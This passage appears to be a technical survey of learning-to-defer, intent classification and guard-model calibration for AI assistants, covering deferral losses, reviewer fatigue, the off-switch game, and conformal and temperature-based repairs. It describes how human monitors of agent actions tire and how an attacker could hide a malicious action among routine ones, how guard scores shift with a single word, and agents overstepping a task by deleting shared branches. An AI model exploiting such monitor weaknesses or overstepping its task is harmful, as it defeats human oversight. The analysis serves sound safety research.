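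With a perfect reviewer, m and f are zero and the condition reduces to the one in the previous section. At the costs used there, the assistant hands over requests with p between 0.0002 and 0.8. If the reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests and blocks 10% of legitimate ones, the range shrinks to between about 0.0004 and 0.0035. Above 0.0035, refusing is better than handing over because the reviewer might let a harmful request through.

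The condition also determines whether to defer the question about igniting a firework display. A reviewer who sees only that question will block the same share of bomb-makers as of show organizers. Then 1 − m equals f and the right-hand side is zero, so consulting the reviewer isn't worthwhile even if it's free. Deferring helps only if the reviewer can tell some harmful users from legitimate ones, and when their requests are identical, that requires information from outside the request.

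For each case, the deferral rule needs good probabilities from the system and a good estimate of the expert's chance of being right. Calibrating the intent estimate addresses only the first.

### How to train a system that defers

A designer could estimate the two probabilities with separate models and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained on both groups without regard to the expert will probably fit neither. The designer would do better to leave the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

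Training the classifier and the deferral decision together avoids this, but the loss is hard to minimize directly. It counts mistakes, so a small change in the model's weights usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, which gives standard training methods no useful slope to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe direct minimization as computationally intractable for most families of models. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count of mistakes.

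The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats deferral as one more class, written ⊥. The network produces a score for each label and one for ⊥, and normalizes them into positive numbers q that sum to 1. For a training case with true label y and expert decision e, the loss is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[e=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The first term raises the score of the true label. The second raises the score for deferral, but only on cases that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this surrogate is consistent, which means that the model that minimizes its expected value also follows the optimal deferral rule. At the minimum, if α is the expert's chance of being right on input x,

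$$q_y = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{1+\alpha}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

Suppose a request is harmful with probability 0.3 and the expert judges such requests correctly 90% of the time. The system then outputs 0.37 for "safe", 0.16 for "harmful" and 0.47 for deferral, so it defers.

These outputs rank the options correctly but aren't the probabilities themselves. The designer can recover α as q⊥/(1 − q⊥), but the result can exceed 1. If an imperfectly trained network outputs 0.6 for deferral, the expert's implied accuracy is 150%. This doesn't matter as long as the system only picks the highest score, but if the fee changes after training, the designer has to compare it with α.

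Consistency is also a weaker promise than it sounds. The proof lets the model be any function at all, whereas a real network belongs to a limited family. Mao and colleagues distinguish three guarantees:

- **Bayes-consistency** is the property just described, with no limit on the model.
- **Realizable H-consistency** applies to a limited family H. If some member of H makes the deferral loss zero, minimizing the surrogate within H also makes it zero.
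- **An H-consistency bound** limits how far a model in H can be from the best deferral loss, given how far it is from the best surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent but not realizable H-consistent, so training with it can miss a perfect solution that the network could represent. Mao and colleagues construct a loss for several experts that has both properties. These guarantees don't help if the training labels are wrong or the expert behaves differently after deployment.

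### Several experts, extra information and fatigue

With several experts and no fees, the system should defer if the best expert on that case is more likely to be right than the system is. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistent losses can still train such systems badly. If the surrogate above is extended with one term for every expert who was right, adding near-duplicates of an expert makes the updates larger without adding a better option. Another loss rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right and lowers the others' scores, so a specialist in rare cases may never be sent any. The paper's own loss gives each expert a separate output for its accuracy. At the loss's minimum, these outputs are true probabilities, which a designer needs in order to change fees later. On Fashion-MNIST,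 a set of small clothing images, this loss did better than the extended surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

An operator can also decide what the expert sees. A reviewer who can't judge the firework question from its wording might do better with the rest of the conversation or the account's history. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* by Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), the system chooses an expert and a source of information together, before it sees what the source contains. For each expert, the best policy finds the option, including no source, that minimizes expected errors plus fees. It then compares the experts on that total.

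The paper proves that an obvious way to train this policy, multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of source, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert B has a cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use A without extra information. With exponential losses, however, training scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The system chooses B because A's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option it would never use.

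Human experts' accuracy also changes over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared correctly, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. When accuracy changes over time, the optimal deferral rule uses the expert's accuracy at that moment. The paper estimates this from the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions, which is available only for cases the system handed over. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this worked better than ignoring time, though the drifting experts were simulated.

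If the expert's performance declines because of the reviews, each case handed over makes the next review a little worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the system the expert's workload so far, so that it can save the expert for cases where they add most. The experts in this study are also simulated, with fatigue curves based on psychological research.

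Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to coding agents. The simulation used 125 agent actions, weighted toward hard cases, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When the system sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind routine ones. If the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. The assumed fatigue curve almost guarantees that sending only some actions to the reviewer works best, and how quickly real approvers of agent actions tire is an empirical question. But if they tire at all, a threshold that is right for one case in isolation sends them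 too many cases.

### Who could be the expert

The standard theory assumes that the training data contain the expert's decisions alongside the right answers, that the expert's accuracy doesn't fall with workload, and that the expert reports an honest judgment. The parties an AI assistant can defer to meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Candidate | Knowledge beyond the request | Training records | Effect of workload | Honesty |
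|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, on authorization | What they wanted | Approvals, but not whether the user meant them | Attention falls | No reason to lie |
| User, on purpose | Their own purpose | Stated reasons, but not the true ones | Small | Reason to lie if the purpose is harmful |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the operator shows them | Decisions, but rarely the true purpose | Accuracy falls | Usually honest |
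| Slower model | None, though it may infer more | Easy to produce for every case | None, apart from time and money | No stake in the request |
| Weaker model | None | Easy to produce for every case | None | No stake in the request |

The user is the obvious expert on authorization, because nobody else knows whether "clean up old branches" meant the shared copies. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that they have to assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. A programmer who wanted only the local copies gone may approve a command without noticing that it deletes the shared ones. The log then records the same approval as if the programmer had wanted the shared copies deleted.

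Users know the purpose of their own requests, but the decision can't be left to them, because a user who means harm will approve their own request, as will everyone else. In the formula above, m is therefore 1 and f is 0, so deferring to the user has the same result as complying, with an added penalty for deferring.

The assistant can still ask the user and treat the reply as evidence. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on deferral by systems that keep learning in use, distinguishes asking from committing in its title. The strength of the evidence depends on how often harmful users lie. Suppose one user in 1,000 intends harm, 95% of legitimate users give an innocent reason, and 90% of harmful users invent one. After an innocent reason, the probability of harm falls only from 0.001 to about 0.00095. A question that a liar finds hard to answer, such as one about the details of the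 show's safety plan, would provide stronger evidence.

A human reviewer has no reason to lie about the user's purpose but usually doesn't know it, which also undermines training. The surrogate loss rewards deferral when the reviewer's decision matches the label, and for purpose the label is often another reader's judgment. If the same reviewers supply both the decisions and the labels, they are right by definition and the system learns to rely on them too much, while with different reviewers it learns only how often they agree. In Turan's study, three language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer agreed only moderately on which agent actions were risky (kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human reviewers might agree more or less.

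Reviewers may also judge a case differently after seeing a machine's decision. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. Reviewers' record on cases they judged alone may therefore overstate how well they correct a machine's decisions.

Complete records are also expensive to collect. Standard training uses every expert's decision on every case, according to Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Their method learns during use from the outcome of whichever option it chose, and the available experts can change. Under their assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks toward zero. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes earlier work that infers missing expert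 decisions statistically, and proposes a method that needs no deferral training. These methods reduce the number of expert decisions a designer has to collect. But Dang's method still needs feedback on whether each chosen action was right, which an operator can often get for a deleted branch but rarely for a question about fireworks.

**A slower model** fits the formal theory best because researchers can run it on every training case and fatigue doesn't affect it. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study cascades, in which each model either answers or passes the case to a more accurate and more expensive one. Costs add up, so if the first model costs 0.01 and the second 0.05, a case that reaches the second costs 0.06. Each decision to pass a case on must therefore account for the cost of later stages. The researchers prove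 that their training loss is consistent for cascades of any length, assuming that each stage captures everything useful from the earlier ones. Like a larger model, a slower one can help only where the request contains clues to the user's intent, for example in a long script or a request in cipher.

A weaker model will usually judge intent worse than the model it replaces, so it is not an expert in this sense. Operators use it as a fallback because its answers give a harmful user less help, and the theory should therefore treat it as a limited answer with a smaller H.

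### The off-switch game and the value of asking

The case for deferring to the user has its own formal model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action with value U to a human. The robot doesn't know U, but the human does. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human allow or stop it. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so proposing it has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse than the alternatives:

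$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of either. If U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better. A robot whose only aim is to benefit the human therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, as long as it is uncertain about U and the human chooses well.

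Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the user wants it to delete the shared branches. Deleting them is worth +1 if the agent is right and −20 if it is wrong.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 | −1.10 |
| Stop | | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Ask a judge who accepts every good action and stops 13.6% of bad ones | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 20 | −0.83 |

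The figure in the last row comes from a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Asking a judge with that success rate is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing. An agent using the previous section's formula for unclear requests would ask, and lose 0.83 on average, because the formula compares asking only with acting.

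Asking beats stopping only if the judge stops at least 55% of bad actions. Real approvers can fall above or below this threshold. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task, so they stopped about 60%. In the example, asking them would be worth +0.09, which even a small penalty for the interruption would cancel out.

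*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula for an imperfect human. The value of asking is the expected gain from good actions times the chance that the human allows them, plus the expected loss from bad actions times the chance that the human allows those. In the second term, the printed theorem mistakenly uses the chance that the human judges correctly, but the proof has the right version. In the example, the printed formula would give +0.63 instead of −0.83, so an agent that used it would ask when it should stop.

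Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered imperfect humans, but of a particular kind. In their model, the probability that the human allows an action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a noisier human. Mistakes are then most likely when little is at stake. However large β is, the human allows a bad action less than half the time, whereas the testers in Anthropic's trial allowed 86.4% of dangerous commands. Someone who approves prompts out of habit is closer to another case in the paper, a human whose answer doesn't depend on U at all. If such a person says yes with probability k, asking is worth k times E[U], which is never better than the best of acting and stopping.

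The off-switch game is about authorization, because U is the value of the action to the person who holds the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes this explicit by treating the human as an informed player who sends the robot a message. In the original game the robot wants what the human wants, so the human has no reason to mislead it. When a bomb-maker asks for help, though, U is positive, and a robot that maximized U would help. If U included the harm to other people, the bomb-maker's approval would no longer depend on whether U was positive, and asking for it would be no more useful than asking someone who always says yes.

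## Laboratory tests of intent classifiers: what they are checked against and how they score

Checking whether a score of 0.8 means 80% requires knowing which of the scored requests really were harmful or unauthorized. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that nobody can know this for intent. They point out that a prediction that an agent will obey a rule, such as a spending limit, can be checked against the bill afterwards, but that nothing observable afterwards shows whether the agent's action was what the user wanted, because the answer was only ever in the user's head.

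Developers have feedback, such as corrections and the share of actions users accept, but Bhatia and Neuman think it measures what users will tolerate more than what they wanted. A programmer whose agent deleted shared branches may let it pass if nobody had touched them for months, but complain about the same action if a colleague lost a week's work. Bhatia and Neuman call this a calibration paradox and list it among the problems they can't solve. They advise presenting the intent estimate as an estimate and setting the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is.

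The argument is convincing for a single action but weaker for many actions taken together, because a developer who knows how often the proxy labels are wrong can correct for the errors. Suppose readers recognize 80% of harmful requests and wrongly mark 1% of legitimate ones as harmful. If they mark 9% of a group of requests as harmful, the true share q satisfies 0.8q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.09, so q is about 10%.

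This correction fails at very low thresholds. In the worked example for a harmful purpose, the assistant should comply only when the probability of harm is below 0.0002. Readers would mark 1.02% of requests in a group with that rate of harm and 1.08% in a group with five times that rate. To tell the two groups apart, a developer would need to know the readers' false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Measuring it that precisely takes a large set of requests whose senders' purposes are known.

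### What researchers use in place of the truth

Tests of intent classifiers usually use annotators' judgments as a stand-in for users' actual intent. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected 1,275 requests to which a set of classifiers had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators read the requests, wrote one sentence on what each user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale. After the researchers collapsed the scale to "safe" and "harmful", annotators who had read the same request agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.55). The new labels matched the source dataset's labels on 72% of the requests, and most of the conflicts were over adversarial requests, whose wording disguises what the user wants.

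Ordinary requests produce less disagreement, but still a good deal. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels, and found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples. On such data, an ECE of 0.05 is smaller than the change that might come from using a different annotator.

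The reviewers for *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) labelled each request as expressed, rather than "a hypothesized latent user intent". If they couldn't determine the requested action, its target, its likely effect or whether the user had authorization, they marked the case uncertain. This is more honest than guessing at the user's purpose, but it gives the firework question the same label whoever sends it.

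A written policy makes labels more consistent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a long document for each category of harm (over 300 lines for harassment). Each document defines separate labels for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and content (harmful material in the conversation). A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the assistant refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may get harmful content without meaning any harm. Berlin and Swanda say earlier safety classifiers do not separate the two.

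They tested the documents on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Using the document for non-violent crime, three people disagreed about intent in 30% of the conversations, and three language models disagreed in 8%. The definition matters at least as much as the reader. When GPT-5.4 labelled the conversations under several published and internal definitions of non-violent crime, any two definitions produced conflicting labels for 21% to 59% of them. But agreement under a policy shows only that readers apply it consistently, and they may still be wrong about the user.

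A benchmark can avoid the problem by inventing its users, because the designer then decides what each one intends. Researchers who test agents fix reference answers for the agents' actions in much the same way. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) first chose a label, such as "benign" or "malicious", and then had a language model write an interaction to fit it. A validation step rejected samples whose text did not give enough evidence for the label. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the users whose purpose doesn't show in their words. A classifier can score well on the remaining samples and still lack the evidence to judge intent in the firework question. The designer also decides how many malicious cases to include, so the benchmark's base rate is not evidence of a real service's.

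An account's later conduct is the closest thing to an observable outcome against which to check an inferred intent. If someone asks about ignition energy on Monday and about getting past stadium security on Tuesday, the second question provides evidence about the first that wasn't available on Monday. Berlin and Swanda note that a company may want to log every sign of harmful intent so that its security team can investigate repeat abusers. But the operator sees only what happens on its own service, so a bomb-maker who got everything they needed from one answer looks the same as a curious student.

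Refusals also prevent the operator from collecting this evidence. If an assistant blocks every request that scores above 0.8, the operator cannot observe what those users would have done with the answer, and can check only scores of 0.8 or below against outcomes. The operator could let a small random sample of blocked requests through, but this would help some of the people the threshold is meant to stop.

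### A probability that doesn't require reading minds

Calibrating a score for harmful purpose makes sense without access to anyone's mind if the score represents the share of all people sending that message in that context who mean harm. In the earlier firework example, the correct score is 0.001 for everyone who asks, including the attacker. Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users who send the same message uses the same idea.

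The reading still requires a sample of senders whose purposes are known. It also depends on what counts as context. The share is probably lower on a pyrotechnics supplier's website than in a general chatbot, and lower still for a user who has been planning a village fête for weeks. With enough detail, the group shrinks to one person, and the share is then 0 or 1. The designer therefore has to specify which information defines the group, and the natural choice is the information available to the assistant when it decides.

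The share of senders is easy to confuse with the share of annotators, which *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would mark the item positive. The two can differ widely. Perhaps no annotator in 100 would call the firework question harmful. A request for a villain's speech praising a massacre might split annotators evenly, although nearly everyone who sends it is writing fiction. A score of 0.5 for that request would match the share of annotators but greatly overstate the share of senders who mean harm.

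*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier calibration gets when researchers can observe the target. Its guard model reads the first few words of an assistant's answer and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be unsafe. To get the true value, the researchers let the assistant continue from the same point 16 times and count how many of the answers a judge model classifies as unsafe. They couldn't repeat a conversation this way with a person such as the firework user. For Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of prompts, the guard model's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best rival.

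### How guard models score

A guard model's probability depends only on the difference between its raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe". If the "unsafe" score is higher by 4, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.98. For that probability to fall to 0.0002, the "safe" score must be higher by 8.5. Training pushes the right word's score above the wrong one's, but this alone doesn't make the probability match how often inputs given that probability are unsafe.

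Liu and colleagues show that a single word can shift these scores. Given a blank space in place of a request, the guard model WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability to "safe", and the first version of Meta's Llama Guard assigned 75.5%. When the request was only the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" dropped to 18.2%.

Their study was the first systematic test of guard-model calibration, covering nine models and twelve datasets. Some datasets test how well the models classify users' requests, and others test how well they classify assistants' answers. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). For several models, including WildGuard, most verdicts had a confidence between 90% and 100%. WildGuard's ECE on requests ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets. On answers to adversarial requests, it ranged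 from 9.2% to 37.3%, depending on which assistant had written the answers.

On adversarial requests, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8%, which combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests flagged, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of unreliability under attack, but overconfidence can't be the main cause. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. The remaining 22 points or so would have to come from correct verdicts in which the model had too little confidence, and a remedy for overconfidence would make that underconfidence worse.

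Guard models have improved since then, though not by an order of magnitude. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which classifies a text by reconstructing it. The model hides some of the words and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that gives the better predictions, and the difference between the two determines the probability. The paper compares LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guard models on public benchmarks. The table shows the results for four of the models, with ranking measured by AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve).

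| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC) | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 |

Qwen3Guard ranks best of all but is the worst calibrated of these four, while Llama Guard 3 ranks worst and has the second-best calibration. Anyone choosing a guard model by its ranking or F1 could easily get poorly calibrated probabilities. LLaDA-Guard is only slightly better calibrated than Llama Guard 3, and its ECE varies from 0.019 to 0.160 across the datasets.

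LLaDA-Guard's probabilities assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is true of hardly any real service. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model's reconstructions are otherwise perfect, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.009.

Better figures exist for models that judge answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a small model that judges an answer in one pass without written reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and declining to judge the least confident half of the cases cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. An abstention threshold needs confidence scores that behave this way. But Na points out that evidence of harm is usually in the answer itself, and reports that reasoning about subtle intent matters for requests but not for answers.

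Training a classifier to state the user's intent helps it classify requests. Ferrao and colleagues trained a model to write down the user's goal before giving its verdict. Its average F1 on five benchmarks was 0.836 when they rewarded it for matching the annotators' description of the goal as well as their label, and 0.818 when they rewarded only the format and the label. The best general-purpose model they tested, GPT-5.4, scored 0.815. F1 measures how well a model sorts requests at one threshold, so these scores can't establish whether the model's probabilities also improved.

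All of these figures depend on labels that mostly describe content. Lek and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its dataset labelled it harmful, toxic, against policy or deserving of refusal. Such labels are an unreliable guide to intent, because a toxic message may come from someone who is only angry and a polite question may come from a bomb-maker. A guard model could therefore have an ECE of zero on them and still be badly wrong about the share of senders who mean harm. LLaDA-Guard's ECE of 0.0875 is also more than 400 times the cut-off of 0.0002 in the worked example, so it can't show whether the scores near that cut-off are right.

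Guard models' verdicts on an assistant's answer also depend on the user's request. Liu and colleagues replaced assistants' answers with a blank space and had Llama Guard 3 classify the blank as the answer. Its average probability of "safe" was 63% when the user's request was safe and 16% when it was unsafe. In 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe answer to a safe request and to an unsafe one. The share of "unsafe" verdicts was higher with the unsafe request, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Letting the request change the verdict is an error when judging the answer but might be reasonable when judging the user, and a test that labels only the answer will count it as miscalibration.

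Users also reword their requests, which can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained only on plainly worded requests was right on 79% of them but on only 59% of adversarially worded ones. A threshold set on one kind of request may therefore fail on another.

### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides the classifier's logits by a number T. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labelled cases, then uses it for everything else. ResponseGuard was already close to calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%, and a single temperature lowered that to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues saw much less improvement. They fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others, as a developer without labels for new traffic would have to. WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell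 from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

**Contextual calibration** needs no labelled cases. The developer gives the guard model a text without content, such as a blank space, and notes the probabilities that come out. Any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" at this point is a bias of the model. For each real request, one divides the probability of each label by its value for the blank text and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard gives a blank space 0.755 for "safe" and 0.245 for "unsafe". A request that scores 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe" then becomes

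$$\frac{0.40/0.245}{0.40/0.245 + 0.60/0.755} \approx 0.67$$

for "unsafe", so the verdict changes. Temperature scaling could never do this, because with two labels it leaves the more probable one ahead.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on requests, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guard models, mostly by a small amount, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank space a score of only 0.005 for "unsafe", and dividing by such a small number inflates the "unsafe" scores of all requests, so that a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.67. As a result, WildGuard appeared almost perfectly calibrated on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists entirely of harmful requests, with an ECE of 0.2%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless texts, its ECE rose to 58.7%, which a developer could not have detected without labels.

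Other repairs give up on the probability and control an error rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with a set of earlier ones. The developer collects n requests that are known to be legitimate and scores them. A new request x with score s(x) gets the value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate requests that score at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

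and the system blocks it if p(x) is at most α, the highest false-block rate that the developer will accept. Suppose there are 999 legitimate requests and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p(x) is 5/1000, or 0.005, and a system with α = 0.01 blocks the request.

The guarantee holds because a new request that is legitimate and comes from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This requires no assumption about the scores themselves, and ties only make the system block less. But the value 0.005 would be the same whether one request in ten or one in a million was harmful, so it is not the probability that the request is legitimate or that it is harmful.

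Bista and colleagues tested how well the method separates phishing and spam from legitimate mail, using about 40,000 emails. This is an easier test than one on users' requests, because the emails were already sorted. Each method had a target false-block rate of 1%.

| Model | Method | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary threshold | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 12.5% |
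| GPT-4o | Ordinary threshold | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 43.6% |

Temperature scaling gave exactly the same results as the ordinary threshold because rescaling the scores left the same emails on each side of it. When Bista and colleagues asked the models for probabilities, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10. The conformal method can't split a group of emails with the same score, so with GPT-4o it could only block too many emails or far too few. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and cut the miss rate to 26.8%, at a false-block rate of 0.5%.

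The same method can also limit the share of attacks that get through. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this by calibrating on malicious conversations. The limit holds provided that future attacks resemble those in the sample.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to build the false-block rate into the score. After each retraining, the developer runs the new model on a large sample of benign cases, calculates what share score above each value, and converts the raw scores to a fixed scale. On this scale, 1% of benign cases score 0.3 or more, 0.1% score 0.5 or more and 0.01% score 0.7 or more. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that threshold when the model changes. Berlin uses only benign cases because attacks change quickly and are hard to collect, while ordinary traffic is plentiful and fairly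 stable.

Berlin tested this on credit-card transactions. For target rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the observed rate was within 2.3% of the target, so a target of 1% might come out as 1.02%. At a target of 0.01%, the error was 7.2%, but this figure is based on only 13 flagged transactions out of 139,315, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.005% and 0.016%. Estimating a rate p to within a fraction r of its value takes about 4/(r²p) benign cases, or 640,000 for a rate of 0.01% and a margin of a quarter.

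Unlike a bank, which eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, an assistant's operator rarely learns which requests were harmful. This makes it hard to get the clean sample of legitimate cases that both Berlin's method and the conformal one need. Suppose one in 1,000 requests in the sample is actually harmful, and these requests score highest. If the target is to block 0.1% of legitimate requests, the harmful ones take up the entire top 0.1% of the sample, and the threshold is set so high that similar requests mostly get through. The opposite error occurs if the sample contains only requests that were easy to clear. Real legitimate requests then score higher than the sample, and the system blocks more of them than the target allows. Bista and colleagues warn of this bias in their own method.

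### Which repairs support a cost-based threshold

The repairs differ in whether they supply the accurate probabilities near the cut-off that a cost-based threshold such as d/H needs.

| Repair | What the developer needs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled cases of both kinds from the same traffic | A better probability, with no guarantee |
| Contextual calibration | A text without content | Sometimes a better probability, with no guarantee |
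| Conformal method on legitimate cases | Legitimate cases from the same traffic | A limit on the false-block rate |
| Conformal method on malicious cases | Malicious cases like the future ones | A limit on the miss rate |
| Berlin's scale | Many benign cases from the same traffic | A known false-block rate at every score |

Only temperature scaling and contextual calibration target the probability itself, so only they could support such a cut-off directly, and they would first need to be checked on labelled requests near it. A limit on one error rate isn't enough. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude's results on the emails hold for requests to an assistant that can only comply or block. The expected loss per request is πHm + (1 − π)Bf, where π is the base rate, m is the miss rate and f is the false-block rate. With H = 1000 and B = 1, the two thresholds compare as follows.

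| Base rate of harm | Cost with the ordinary threshold | Cost with the conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.020 |

The conformal threshold meets its guarantee on false blocks in both rows, but it has the lower expected loss only when fewer than about one request in 2,000 is harmful. A developer who knows the base rate and both error rates at every threshold can find the threshold with the lowest expected loss this way, without calibrated probabilities, as long as H and B are the same for every request. If they differ, as they do between explosives and petty fraud, the developer needs the base rate and both error rates separately for each kind of request.

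## Changes of user population: base rates, groups and traffic

Developers fit a threshold to one population of users and then apply it to another as a chatbot gains customers, opens in a new country or adds a feature that attracts different users. The share of harmful users may change while each kind of user writes the same way. The mix of requests may change, for example to more code and less homework, while the likely intent behind any given request stays the same. Or the likely intent behind the same words may change. A question about how malware survives a restart is routine from a security professional and more worrying from a novice with no system to defend.

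Here x is the request and y is the user's purpose. When the share of harmful users changes, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. When the mix of requests changes, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. When the meaning of a request changes, P(y | x) changes.

### When the share of harmful users changes

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones. The table shows its results for a million requests.

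| Base rate of harm | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 3,960 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 3,996 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, and only its users differ. For half of its blocks to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its false-block rate would have to be 0.0095%, about a fortieth of the actual rate.

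A filter that is right in only 2.3% of its blocks can still be worth using, depending on the losses it prevents and causes. With H = 1000 and B = 1, as in the earlier worked example, the 95 correct blocks prevent a loss of 95,000 and the 4,000 wrong ones cause a loss of 4,000, so the filter is well worth using. With H = 10 and B still 1, it prevents a loss of 950 and causes a loss of 4,000, so the operator should raise its threshold or switch it off.

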